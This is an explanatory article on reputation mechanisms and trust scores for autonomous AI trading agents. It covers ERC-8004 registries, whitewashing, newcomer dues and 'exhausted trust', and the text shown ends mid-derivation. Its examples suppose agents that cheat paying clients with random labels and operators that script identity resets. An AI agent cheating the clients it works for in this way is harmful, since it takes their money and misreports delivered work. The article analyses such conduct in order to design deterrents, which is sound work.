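# Reputation mechanisms for autonomous AI agents and the problem of exhausted trust

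## What a reputation mechanism does and why AI agents are being given one

A reputation mechanism is a set of rules that turns a party's past conduct into information strangers can use to decide whether to deal with it. Seller ratings on eBay are a familiar example. Since 2025 developers have been building similar mechanisms for AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that buy, sell and take on tasks with little human supervision. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and gains or loses by what it does. The mechanism ties a record of conduct to an identity, such as an account or a cryptographic key, and often reduces the record to one number, a trust score.

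Suppose a research agent working for a small firm needs another agent to label 5,000 photographs by the evening. Three agents each offer to do it for $10. The research agent has never dealt with any of them, doesn't know who operates them, and has to pay before it sees any labels. It knows only their trust scores, which are 97, 88 and 41, so it will probably hire the agent with the 97. Whether that is wise depends on where the score came from and on what that agent would lose by taking the $10 and sending back random labels.

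### Signal and sanction

The score can help the research agent in two ways. It may be a signal, giving evidence about the other agent, such as whether its model labels photographs well or whether its operator is honest. It may also be a sanction. If cheating a client lowers the score, and a lower score drives away future clients, the agent with the 97 has a reason to do the work properly even if its operator has no scruples.

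Signals matter because of what economists call adverse selection. Spagnolo and Dini explain in a chapter on procurement that it arises when the value of a purchase depends on a characteristic of the seller that the buyer cannot observe. Sanctions matter because of moral hazard, which arises when the buyer cannot control how hard the seller tries after they agree on a deal, even if the buyer knows exactly how able the seller is.

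A score can do one of these jobs and fail at the other. Suppose each agent's score comes from a single test it takes when it registers. The score might separate good labellers from bad ones very well, but an agent that had passed could cheat every client afterwards and keep its score. Now suppose that all the agents run the same model, and all their operators know that one cheated client will ruin them. The score deters them all from cheating, so every agent scores 100 and the research agent learns nothing by comparing them. In *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, Chrysanthos Dellarocas analysed markets of this second kind, in which buyers already know the sellers' costs and abilities and the only aim is to get high effort from sellers as often as possible.

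There is evidence of the same split in a real market. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, studied a rule change that made buyers' ratings of sellers less biased. Buyers became significantly more satisfied, but sellers did not leave in greater numbers, although more should have left if better ratings worked mainly by exposing bad sellers. This suggests that the sellers who stayed behaved better, so the ratings worked more as a sanction than as a filter.

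The score of the agent rated 41 works well as a signal, since clients can see that they should stay away. But it may no longer work as a sanction. If nobody hires an agent at 41, it loses nothing when its score falls to 30. "Exhausted trust" is a working name, not an established term, for this condition, in which an agent's standing is so low that further bad conduct does it little or no harm.

### The trust game

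A single labelling job provides the numbers needed to calculate whether the threat of a lower score is large enough to keep an agent honest. The client moves first, and either pays the agent $10 up front or walks away. If paid, the agent either labels the photographs, which costs it $6 in computing, or sends back random labels, which costs it almost nothing. Good labels are worth $15 to the client.

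| What happens | Client gains | Agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Client walks away | $0 | $0 |
| Client pays, agent does the work | $5 | $4 |
| Client pays, agent cheats | −$10 | $10 |

This is a version of what economists call a trust game. If the client and the agent will never meet again and nobody keeps a record, the agent makes $10 by cheating and $4 by working, so it cheats. A client who expects this turns down a trade that would have left the pair $9 better off.

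With a record, the agent's choice also settles what standing it carries into the next period. Write V_G for the value of entering that period in good standing, meaning all the profit the agent can expect from then on, and V_B for the value of entering it in bad standing. A payoff next period is usually worth less than the same payoff today, so both values need multiplying by a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff in the next period is worth now. An agent that does the work gets 4 + δV_G. An agent that cheats gets 10 + δV_B. Honesty is at least as good a choice when the extra $6 from cheating is no more than δ(V_G − V_B). Writing g for the gain from cheating, the general condition is:

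g ≤ δ (V_G − V_B)

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and clients hire an agent in good standing once every period but never hire one in bad standing. Good standing is then worth 4 + (0.9 × 4) + (0.81 × 4) + ... = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or $40, and bad standing is worth nothing. The right-hand side is 0.9 × 40 = $36, which exceeds the $6 gain from cheating, so the agent stays honest. It would stay honest at any discount factor down to 0.6, which is the cost of the work divided by its price. Prices must therefore exceed costs for the market to stay honest, because an agent that sold its work at cost would have no profits to lose.

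*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats this kind of reputation as capital. An agent builds it through past work, then either draws income from it through future demand or liquidates it all at once by cheating. In the model, demand depends on both how good the reputation is and its maturity, the amount of evidence behind it, so a 97 from three jobs brings in less business than a 97 from three thousand. Unlike the simple condition, the model also accounts for the fact that a better reputation attracts bigger jobs, which offer more to gain by cheating. The $36 that keeps the labelling agent honest on $6 jobs would not be enough on a single job that cost $50 to do properly.

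### What the condition assumes

The comfortable margin in the example depends on a lasting identity. If an operator can drop a ruined identity and register a new one, V_B is no longer zero. If starting again costs $5 in fees and lost business, then bad standing is worth $35, the right-hand side shrinks to 0.9 × 5 = $4.50, and cheating becomes profitable.

Somebody also has to notice the cheating and record it. Suppose only one cheated client in ten finds out that the labels are random. The expected loss is then a tenth of $36, or $3.60, which is again less than $6. For the expected loss to reach $6, at least one cheated client in six has to find out. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) analyzes a version of this problem in which a transaction has only two possible outcomes and buyers observe the seller's effort imperfectly.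 The problem can be worse with agents than it was with parcels, because the client may have hired another agent to avoid looking at 5,000 photographs.

Some clients never check the record, so they still hire agents in permanent bad standing. Such an agent has no reason to do the work, so it keeps the full $10 each time. If a third of clients ignore scores, bad standing is worth about $33 and the condition only just holds. If half ignore them, bad standing is worth $50, more than the $40 an honest agent can expect.

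Finally, the agent must expect enough future income to make its reputation worth protecting. If its operator has a 50% chance of retiring it after each period, the effective discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.45, below the 0.6 required for honesty. An agent set up for one afternoon's project has almost no future income to protect. The condition also assumes that whoever makes the choice weighs future income, which a language model may not do.

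Feedback on eBay met these conditions well enough to be useful. After receiving the goods, the buyer rated the seller positive, neutral or negative. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, describes a centralised system in which eBay could store the ratings for the long term and audit them. A company that controls the accounts can also make identities harder to replace. Gatta and colleagues list the usual means: suspension, verified payment details, business credentials and sometimes identity checks. Buyers also acted on the ratings. The survey cites research showing that reputable sellers commanded higher prices, which gave those sellers future income to protect.

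Sellers on such sites were also subject to ordinary law. In *Cooperation Without Enforcement?*, Bakos and Dellarocas compared online reputation with litigation as ways of assuring quality, and asked whether reputation could be more efficient than the threat of a lawsuit. For a $10 job between two programs whose operators may live on different continents, a lawsuit is barely a threat, so assuring quality depends mostly on the reputation record.

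### How agents find and pay one another

Much of the case for letting AI agents trade is that they lower the cost of trading. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents can take over the tasks that make markets costly to use, such as learning prices, negotiating terms and monitoring compliance, at very low marginal cost. They also expect people to use agents to find and evaluate other agents. Andrew Shikiar of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, notes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents already book travel, negotiate terms and complete purchases for people, but that nobody has a reliable way to confirm who or what is on the other end of a transaction.

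Developers dealt with messages and payments before they dealt with trust. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is an open standard for the messages. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent using A2A publishes an agent card, a file in a set format that lists its abilities and contact address. Another agent can look up the card and hand over a task without a human arranging it. The first stable version came out in March 2026, and the project moved to the foundation that August. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) reported that more than 150 organisations supported the standard in April, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, counted only five of 22 AI firms using it in November.

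For payments there is x402, which dates from May 2025. It lets a program pay for data, computing or some other service over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The seller's server returns an invoice, and the buyer's software settles it within the same exchange, typically in stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to an ordinary currency. (A later proposal, ERC-8183 of February 2026, adds escrow, so that the seller gets the money only after an evaluator has accepted the work.)

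These two tools let the research agent talk to the labelling agents and pay one of them, but they don't help it choose which one.

### ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), dated 13 August 2025, proposed filling that gap with public registries on Ethereum-compatible blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. It said that A2A assumes the agent giving the task and the agent doing it already trust each other. The registries began running on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026.

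The design has three parts. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number, as a token its owner can transfer, and a link to a file describing the agent's services and how to reach them. The Reputation Registry collects feedback from clients. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might redo the task, risking its own money if it reports falsely, or verify a proof from secure hardware that the agent ran the intended program.

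*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that each piece of feedback in the deployed version contains the client's blockchain address, the agent's number, a positive or negative value, and two free-form tags naming what the value measures, such as uptime or success rate. The client can add a link to a file with details of the task and proof of an x402 payment. Any address can rate an agent except its owner's and those the owner has authorised to manage it. A client can revoke a rating, but the registry flags the entry rather than deleting it. Anyone can attach a response to a rating, for instance to show that the client got a refund.

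Earlier drafts were stricter about who could leave feedback. In the August 2025 text, an agent accepting a task also authorised the client to rate it. A later draft on the Ethereum proposals site kept the authorisation and added a fixed scale from 0 to 100. The running version has neither. Agents can no longer silence critics by withholding permission, which strengthens the sanction. But feedback has also become very easy to fake, because reviewers do not have to show that they were ever clients.

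*What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) describes one purchase that uses all of these tools, and its steps fit the labelling job. The research agent searches the Identity Registry for agents that advertise image labelling, opens a candidate's file and reads its feedback. It agrees on the task over A2A and pays the x402 invoice. Afterwards it posts a rating with a reference to the payment, so the next client can see that this reviewer paid for something.

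The research agent will not find the 97 anywhere in the registries, because ERC-8004 stores feedback but sets no formula for turning it into a score. De Rossi and colleagues expected specialised services to do the scoring elsewhere. Singh reports an early argument in the public discussion that a single official number would invite gaming and give too much power to whoever produced it. The registry offers a summary function, but the caller has to name the reviewers whose ratings should count. The documentation for one programming library, docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, says the specification requires this because a summary of everybody's ratings would be open to spam and to one person posing as many reviewers.

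Third parties supply the scores, and they calculate them differently. HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal): ERC-8004 Feedback Summary (Informative)* is a format for reporting the plain average rating and the number of ratings. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, a website for browsing the registries, uses a weighted sum: 50% for feedback, 20% for signs that the reviewers are separate people, and 15% each for validation and reliability. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), the site must first discard values that are not grades, because a client can submit a response time in the same field.

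The choice of formula can change who gets hired. An agent might have ratings that average 96 but come from suspicious-looking reviewers, so that Quicknode's four parts are 96 for feedback, 20 for the reviewers, and 80 each for validation and reliability. The plain average of its ratings is 96, but its weighted score is 48 + 4 + 12 + 12, or 76. Clients who use the average would rank it next to the agent at 97, while those who use the weighted score would rank it below the agent at 88. The gap between V_G and V_B also depends on which formula clients use, so the operator cannot easily work out how much it would lose by cheating one client.

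*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a platform that agents query before they use a tool, data source or service, and to which they submit ratings with evidence afterwards. Unlike designs that leave the scoring formula open, Cairn has one built-in rule, a statistical estimate that gives old ratings less weight and treats scores based on few ratings cautiously.

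As of September 2026, ERC-8004 was still formally a draft, and its designers had already reworked it once. The identity and reputation registries were running on more than twenty networks, but the Validation Registry was not. According to Singh, the developers had withdrawn it to rework it with specialists in secure hardware. The standard's main evidence of an agent's conduct is therefore the client's report, which in the labelling job is reliable only to the extent that the client is willing to check the labels.

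ASPERN's *rating changes*, a data company's live tally, showed about 2.36 million registry entries at the start of December 2026. Far fewer of these are working agents. When Xiong and colleagues examined registrations up to mid-May, only 3% on Ethereum had a valid file and at least one live service, compared with 4% and 15% on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. ASPERN found 236,802 agents with any rating, and 92% of those had only one rater. A record also may not stay with the operator who earned it, because the owner of an ERC-8004 identity can sell the token with its history attached, or abandon it and register another.

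## Abandoning a bad record: whitewashing and the treatment of newcomers

The operator of the labelling agent rated 41 can register the same program under a new key and offer it to new clients as an unrated agent, instead of trying to win back the old ones. Researchers use the term whitewashing for abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one.

A whitewasher uses its identities one after another, whereas the operator behind a Sybil attack uses several at once, so that they pose as independent parties and can, for example, praise one another. An honest newcomer has no earlier identity to hide, but its account looks the same to clients as a whitewasher's new one, because neither has a history. Feldman and Chuang stress in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* that nobody can tell the two apart, so any treatment that deters whitewashers also falls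 on legitimate newcomers.

Whitewashing is much older than AI agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a newspaper story about a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. After the members found her out, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banned her, she joined another. eBay tried to limit the problem by letting members change their names while keeping their feedback attached, but a member could still get a new email address and register again.

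### What a bad record must be worth

In the trust game an agent stays honest if g ≤ δ(V_G − V_B), so that the gain from cheating is no more than the discounted loss of good standing. The option of a new identity limits that loss. Write V_N for the value of entering a period with a fresh identity and c for the cost of getting one. An operator with a ruined identity can always start again and have V_N − c, so it keeps the old identity only if

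V_B ≥ V_N − c

If clients punish more harshly than this, every agent with a bad record leaves, and the extra harshness deters nobody. (Any rule for letting agents recover has to respect the same floor.) The worst that clients can do to a cheat is therefore to leave it with V_N − c, and the condition for honesty becomes

g ≤ δ (V_G − V_N + c)

The only deterrents to cheating and then starting over under a new identity are the price of that identity and the worse treatment newcomers get compared with established agents. If new identities are free and newcomers are treated just as well, an operator gains by cheating, however much it cares about the future.

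In the labelling example, the gain from cheating is $6 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the two amounts must add up to at least 6 ÷ 0.9, or $6.67, to deter cheating. Suppose a new identity costs $1 and clients pay unrated agents the usual $10. An honest operator can expect a discounted total of $39 after the $1 fee. An operator that cheats every client and buys a new identity each period makes $9 per period, for a discounted total of $90.

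Now suppose clients pay only $4 for an unrated agent's first job. An honest newcomer loses $2 on that job and then earns $4 in every later period, so its identity is worth −$2 + $36 = $34, or $33 after the fee. The serial cheat now makes $3 each time it cheats.

| Price of an unrated agent's first job | Honest operator expects | Serial cheat expects |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $39 | $90 |
| $4 | $33 | $30 |

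Honesty wins, but not by much, because the $6 discount and the $1 fee come to just over $6.67.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang derived the same threshold using a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. Most players use tit-for-tat, cooperating with strangers and afterwards copying whatever the partner did last. Whitewashers always defect and change identity after every encounter. When identities are free, whitewashers take over. When an identity costs C, tit-for-tat survives if C > (T − R)/w, where T is the payoff for cheating a cooperative partner, R is the payoff when both cooperate, and w is the discount factor. The labelling agent's values of T = $10, R = $4 and w = 0.9 again give a threshold of $6.67.

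### Why newcomers pay dues

A $4 first job is hard on an honest newcomer. Friedman and Resnick proved that a community where new names are free mostly can't avoid treating newcomers this way.

In their model, many players meet in random pairs each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. At the end of each period, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Anyone can take a new name for free. Everybody can look up what each name has done, but not who is behind it. The average payoff per period measures cooperation, from 1 if everyone always cooperates to 0 if nobody does.

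When names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last period, and defect for one period against anyone who broke it. Even if players defect by accident with a small probability ε, the average payoff stays above 1 − 2ε. The rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can defect, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer.

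In theory, collective punishment deters defection even when players can change their names. If everyone defects forever after a single defection, a new name offers no protection. But one mistake or one malicious player then ends cooperation permanently. A shorter collective punishment doesn't help in a large population either, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

Friedman and Resnick call the arrangement that survives "paying your dues". Established players cooperate with one another, and so do newcomers. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player is sometimes allowed to defect.

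Established players must take dues from newcomers often enough to cancel the gain from cheating. A player who defects when it should have cooperated gains 1. With probability 1 − α, it is still around next period and has to play as a newcomer. It then loses 2 if an established partner takes dues from it, because it gets −1 instead of 1, and it loses 1 if it meets another newcomer, from whom it could have collected dues had it kept its standing. Since a fraction α of the players are newcomers, the average loss is 2 − α. Established players must therefore take dues with a probability of at least 1 ÷ ((1 − α)(2 − α)), which is about 58% if a tenth of the players leave each period.

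The average payoff is then 1 − α/(2 − α), apart from small terms for mistakes and population size. Each newcomer lowers the community's total payoff once, by a little over half a unit, so the total loss depends on the number of newcomers. This loss is 0.5% of the possible payoff if 1% of players leave each period, 5% if a tenth leave and 11% if a fifth leave.

The proof that no other arrangement does noticeably better covers values of α below 0.3 and has two main steps. First, established players must on average do sufficiently better than newcomers, or players would gain by cheating and returning as newcomers. Second, the most efficient way to create that gap is for established players to defect against newcomers. Each defection takes 2 units from the newcomer and gives 1 to the established player, which opens a gap of 3 for a total loss of 1. Making newcomers start with small, low-value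 deals among themselves is less efficient, because nobody gains what they give up. Punishing newcomers only after a period in which someone cheated would be fairer, but in a large population someone cheats in nearly every period.

In practice, dues are often less harsh. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but shipped to established buyers immediately, and collectors of *Magic* cards who expected the trader without a reputation to send his cards first. A price cut like the labelling agent's is milder still in one respect, because the client gains the $6 that the newcomer gives up. Nothing is wasted unless the low price keeps an honest agent away.

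### Entry fees and once-only identifiers

A community can discourage players from abandoning a bad record by charging for names. Friedman and Resnick considered dividing the fees equally among the players who took part in the previous period. An honest player would, on average, recover its fee over time, while anyone who kept changing names would subsidise the rest. But the payments would tempt people to stay after losing interest, and players who expected to leave early would not recover their money.

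If somebody else keeps the fees, those problems go away, but a single fee has to suit every player. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a tenth of players leave each period, so a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10. Some players are poor, and others are so wealthy that money matters to them only a hundredth as much. A wealthy player who cheats gains 1 and has to pay the fee again with probability 0.9. The fee must therefore be about 111 to deter cheating, and no poor player would pay that for a benefit of 10.

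The same thing happens when agents do jobs of different sizes. If an agent can save $50 by cheating on one job, it takes a fee, or a fee plus dues, of at least $55.56 to keep it honest. The labelling agent would never pay that, because its whole future profit is worth $40.

Friedman and Resnick preferred a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary that knows who people are gives each person at most one such name for each arena, such as a marketplace. People can still use ordinary names, but players defect against anyone who does, so a person who wants to be trusted commits to the name that cannot be replaced. With permanent names, the mild rule works again, newcomers owe no dues, and differences in wealth no longer matter.

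The intermediary can sign a pseudonym without learning whose it is. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptographic technique, called a blind signature, with the analogy of an envelope. A woman writes her chosen pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that she has not requested a signature before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, which she can take out and show to anyone.

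This has drawbacks too. Somebody must first verify real identities, and the intermediary must be a monopolist, or at least share its list with any competitor, since otherwise a person could get one name from each. People can also borrow other people's identities. A name that covers all of eBay makes its owner more accountable than one that covers a single category of goods, but it also lets strangers connect purchases that the owner would rather keep separate. With software, an operator can make another agent by copying a file, so a limit of one name would have to apply to the operator, and each agent would have to be tied to an operator whom somebody has identified.

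### Turnover and the treatment of strangers

Peer-to-peer file sharing gave researchers an early case of programs dealing with one another under names that anyone could create for free. Users could download files without offering any in return, which is known as free-riding. Feldman and Chuang's survey cites a 2005 finding that 85% of users of the Gnutella network were free-riders.

*Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) models users who differ in generosity. A user contributes if their generosity is at least as great as the current cost of contributing. This cost is 1 divided by the share of users who contribute, so it falls as more users contribute. If generosity is spread evenly between 0 and 5, contribution can hold steady with about 72% of users contributing at a cost of about 1.4 each. If the maximum generosity falls below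 4, no positive level of contribution can be sustained and the system collapses.

Giving free-riders worse service can prevent this, provided the system recognises them. It cannot recognise whitewashers, so the alternative is to give every newcomer worse service for a while. Typpi's *Game theory in peer-to-peer networks* describes the model's comparison of free identities with permanent ones, under which newcomers can be spared this penalty. Penalising newcomers seriously reduced performance only when turnover was high. This agrees with Friedman and Resnick's formula, although the two models are quite different.

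*Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) compared ways of treating strangers in simulations. The population started with equal numbers of users who always helped, users who never helped, and users who helped others according to how much those others had given. The users who never helped changed identity after every transaction. Cooperation failed completely when the third group helped all strangers. It succeeded when that group helped no strangers, but only if users could see one another's dealings with third parties and some unconditional helpers were there at the start. With private records alone, two well-meaning strangers would refuse each other and never start cooperating.

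An adaptive policy did better overall. A user following it helps a stranger with a probability equal to the services recent strangers have provided divided by the services they have consumed. If recent strangers provided half as much as they consumed, the user helps the next one half the time. With shared records, this policy worked as well as refusing all strangers until turnover reached about 10% of the population after every transaction. It could also start cooperation when records were private.

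A fixed policy has to be stingy toward newcomers. In Feldman and Chuang's evolutionary model with shared records, players who discriminate can beat whitewashers only if they help strangers less than half the time, and even that may not be enough. The exact figure depends on an assumption that half of the discriminating players start with a good record, so it shouldn't be given too much weight. But the labelling example also required a stingy policy, since a discount of less than $5.67 would have left the serial cheat ahead.

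### Automation, copies and identities for sale

Much of what discourages a person from taking a new name is the effort of setting it up. A script can do that work for an agent, creating a key, registering it, publishing a new agent card and retiring the old identity whenever its score falls below a chosen level. On a cheap blockchain, c is then little more than a transaction fee, and nearly all of the $6.67 has to come from dues.

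Copies create a larger difficulty. The calculation above assumed that an operator works as a newcomer only after its old identity is ruined. Suppose instead that the operator has only enough ordinary work for one agent and runs a second copy beside it under a new name. The copy does its first job for $4, at a loss of $2, and pays the $1 fee. Meanwhile, the old identity cheats a client and gains an extra $6. The replacement has cost $3 in cash, not the $7 it seemed to cost before, so the operator comes out $3 ahead. To eliminate this profit, clients would have to pay no more than $1 for a newcomer's first job, which raises the loss on the job to $5 and the cost of the replacement to $6.

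Preparing identities is even easier if clients look only at age. An operator can register a hundred today, leave them idle for six months and then use them as needed. Dues work better when every new identity has to do real work at a loss. Unless faking feedback is itself expensive, the client must also be independent of the operator, who might otherwise hire its own agent and post a good rating.

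Copies of an agent can also share one name. If ten copies each take one prepaid job before the first client posts a rating, the operator gains $60 by cheating on all ten jobs but has paid dues for only one identity. Either the dues need to grow with the number of jobs an agent may hold at once, or clients need to limit that number while the agent is new.

An operator can also skip the newcomer stage by buying an identity that already has a good record, which the ERC-8004 registries openly allow. A client could check the public ledger and treat a transferred identity as a new one. But if the seller hands over its private key instead, the ledger has no record of the change.

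Selling names can have benefits. Friedman and Resnick cite two models by the economist Steven Tadelis. In one, names pass from more skilled sellers to less skilled ones, so a good name still signals skill, but more weakly. In the other, owners can sell their names privately when they leave, which gives them a reason to behave well until then. This second effect can occur in the labelling example. An identity in good standing saves its buyer $7 in dues and fees. An operator about to retire its agent would gain $6 by cheating the last client, but selling the name for $7 next period is worth $6.30 today, so it does the work. But if other operators use spare copies to build up identities for sale, competition will push the price towards the $3 that each identity costs them. A $3 sale next period is worth only $2.70 today, so the retiring operator cheats.

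However, a fresh identity still lacks a history, which is hard to build quickly if it must consist of paid jobs for many unrelated clients. Whitewashing is therefore attractive only to an agent whose record is worth less than a blank one. An agent with 3,000 good ratings and one bad one would be foolish to start again. eBay users valued positive feedback for much the same reason. Friedman and Resnick mention a buyer who, after an accidental mix-up, received a cheque for more than he had paid and a request not to leave a negative comment.

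A blank record is a greater handicap when more competitors have good records. In the ERC-8004 registries, where most entries have no ratings, a whitewasher hardly stands out. Whitewashers will stand out more if clients become used to dealing with agents that have long records.

### Who pays for the suspicion

Dues may shut out honest entrants and protect the agents already in the market. There is some evidence for the first concern. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw studied 136 wikis that began requiring contributors to have accounts. Low-quality contributions fell, but high-quality ones fell by much more, and even people who already had accounts contributed less. Dues could deter more entrants than this, since working at a loss is a far greater burden than opening an account. But wiki editors are unpaid, and an agent that expects $4 from every later job has more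 reason to put up with a bad start.

An agent that expects only one job has no such reason. With a $4 first job and a $1 fee, an honest agent that does one job and leaves loses $3, while a dishonest one makes $3. Among short-lived agents, these dues therefore drive away the honest ones. Lowering the first price to $1 removes the dishonest agent's profit but raises the honest agent's loss to $6. Friedman and Resnick's result helps little here because it covers populations in which fewer than three in ten players leave each period, and an agent built for one project leaves after the first. One response is to attach the record to the operator, which could then pay dues once and send out as many short-lived agents as it liked.

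In Friedman and Resnick's model, established players collect the dues that newcomers pay, so they would gain from demanding more than is needed to keep players honest. This can be avoided if newcomers pay by charging lower prices, because the money then goes to clients and incumbents face cheaper competition. The adaptive policy also helps, because it requires less of newcomers when recent newcomers have behaved well. But an incumbent could exploit it to keep rivals out by sending in a stream of badly behaved strangers, so that clients turn away the honest ones. This would cost the incumbent almost nothing if new identities are free.

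Once-only identifiers spare honest newcomers the dues, but they also prevent agents from abandoning a bad record. That does little harm under Friedman and Resnick's rule, which punishes a defector for a single period. It does much more harm if clients refuse to hire an agent again after a bad rating, especially since, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, a temporary network fault can give even an honest participant a low reputation. A very high fee for new identities has the same effect. In the labelling example, an operator with a ruined identity would not pay more than $34 for a fresh one. If the fee were higher, it would keep the old name, and if a careless client paid it $10 in advance, it would have no reason to label the photographs.

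## When a low score stops deterring bad conduct

The agent rated 41 still gets an occasional job. A client who never checks scores pays it $10 in advance, and its operator must decide whether to spend $6 on labelling the photographs. Clients who do check scores already avoid the agent, so the threat of losing them no longer keeps it honest as it did when its score was 97, even though the rules of the reputation mechanism have not changed.

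### What one more offence costs

The trust game had only two standings, good and bad, but a real score has many levels. Write V(s) for the value of entering a period with score s, and V(s⁻) for the value of entering it with the score that follows one more offence. If every offence goes on the record, the agent stays honest when

g ≤ δ (V(s) − V(s⁻))

An agent's trust is exhausted when its score is so low that V(s) and V(s⁻) are nearly equal. The right-hand side is then close to zero, and the agent will cheat for almost any gain.

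Aperjis, Zeckhauser and Miao (2014), in *Variable temptations and black mark reputations*, derive a version of this condition that allows for mistakes in the record. Their agents collect black marks, which are publicly recorded betrayals, and meet a different temptation in each deal. An agent with b marks resists any temptation up to

δ (1 − r − q) (v(b) − v(b + 1))

where v(b) is the value of having b marks, r is the chance that a betrayal goes unrecorded, and q is the chance that an honest agent gets a mark anyway. Suppose the next mark would cost an agent $10 in future profit and the discount factor is 0.9. With a perfect record, the agent resists temptations of up to $9. If a fifth of betrayals go unrecorded and a tenth of honest deals earn a mark, it resists only up to $6.30. Better records would fix that problem, but they do nothing about exhausted trust, because the amount in the last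 bracket is zero however accurate the record is.

Whether an agent has exhausted trust depends on the difference between what it expects to earn now and what it would expect to earn after another offence, so an agent can earn good money and still have exhausted trust. If half of clients ignore scores, the labelling agent in bad standing can still expect $50, and it would expect the same after another offence.

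When new identities are cheap, the threat of a lower score stops deterring bad conduct sooner. Once an agent's current identity is worth no more to its operator than a new one minus the cost of obtaining it, the operator loses nothing by committing another offence, even if the score could still fall much further.

### Other reasons to cheat

Agents with excellent scores have the most to lose by cheating, but they still cheat when the gain is large enough. If the labelling agent in good standing cheats on a job that would cost it $50 to do properly, it gives up a high reputation to avoid that expense. Clients could keep such an agent honest by giving it smaller jobs. That doesn't work on an agent with exhausted trust, which will cheat on small jobs as readily as on large ones.

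An incompetent agent can get the same low score without cheating. If its model can't tell a cat from a fox, it will return bad labels no matter how much its operator would lose. Clients are right to avoid this agent, but avoiding it can't deter the errors, because the agent doesn't choose to make them.

Some agents' conduct may never have depended on their scores. A program built to finish each job at the lowest cost, regardless of the effect on later jobs, would cheat at a score of 97 just as it does at 41. An agent with exhausted trust, by contrast, behaved well when it had something to lose and would do so again in that position. A client can't distinguish these problems from a single bad job at a score of 41, but could do so by comparing the agent's conduct at different scores.

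### Some hard cases

Suppose an operator is about to retire an agent rated 97. The agent will get no more business, so its score is worth nothing to it and the threat of a lower one no longer deters bad conduct. This isn't a case of exhausted trust, because the retirement removed the deterrent and a higher score wouldn't restore it.

Another agent has 3,000 ratings that average 97. One rating of zero lowers the average to 96.97, which no client will notice, so this agent also loses almost nothing by its next offence. But if it keeps cheating, its score will eventually fall far enough to frighten clients, and the deterrent will return. A further fall in the score does not restore the deterrent for an agent with exhausted trust.

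The third case is an agent whose score is zero and cannot fall. It can still have a reason to work honestly if it can recover quickly. Suppose that one honest job would restore its good standing, that a tenth of clients ignore scores, and that one of them has just hired it. If it does the work, it makes $4 now and has good standing worth $40 from the next period, which together are worth $40 after discounting. If it cheats, it makes $10 now but has to wait for another careless client before it can redeem itself, for a total of about $29. The agent therefore does better to do the work, but if recovery took three honest jobs, with an average wait of ten periods for each, it would do better to go on cheating.

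The cost of an offence therefore has to include any improvement the agent gives up. Where good work raises the score, V(s) in the condition should be the value of the standing that good work leads to. Trust is exhausted when cheating lowers that value by little or nothing, which happens at the bottom of the scale only if the way back is closed or very slow. (A low score can also sit just above a large drop, as when one more mark would bring permanent exclusion.)

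### Cheating at the top and at the bottom

The model by Gatta and colleagues covers both cashing in and having nothing to lose. An agent's score and the depth of its record each lie between 0 and 1. In the numerical examples, clients entrust the agent each period with a volume of business equal to the square root of the product of score and depth, so a score of 0.64 and a depth of 0.25 give a volume of 0.4.

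An honest agent earns a fee, f, on each unit of volume. A cheat takes a larger share, θ, then pays a re-entry cost, κ, and restarts with a small volume, v₀. The examples use f = 0.06, θ = 0.7, and a restart score and depth of 0.01 each, which give v₀ = 0.01.

If scores change very slowly, an honest agent with volume v keeps nearly the same volume for good, and its fees are worth fv ÷ (1 − δ). An agent that cheats once and works honestly afterwards gets θv − κ + δfv₀ ÷ (1 − δ). Without deposits, which would reduce what the cheat keeps, the two are equal at a volume of

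v* = ((1 − δ)κ − δfv₀) ÷ (θ(1 − δ) − f)

The sign of the denominator determines whether agents above or below v* cheat. If a cheating agent can take more from a unit of volume than an honest agent would ever earn on it in fees, the denominator is positive and agents above v* cheat. When it is negative, agents below v* cheat.

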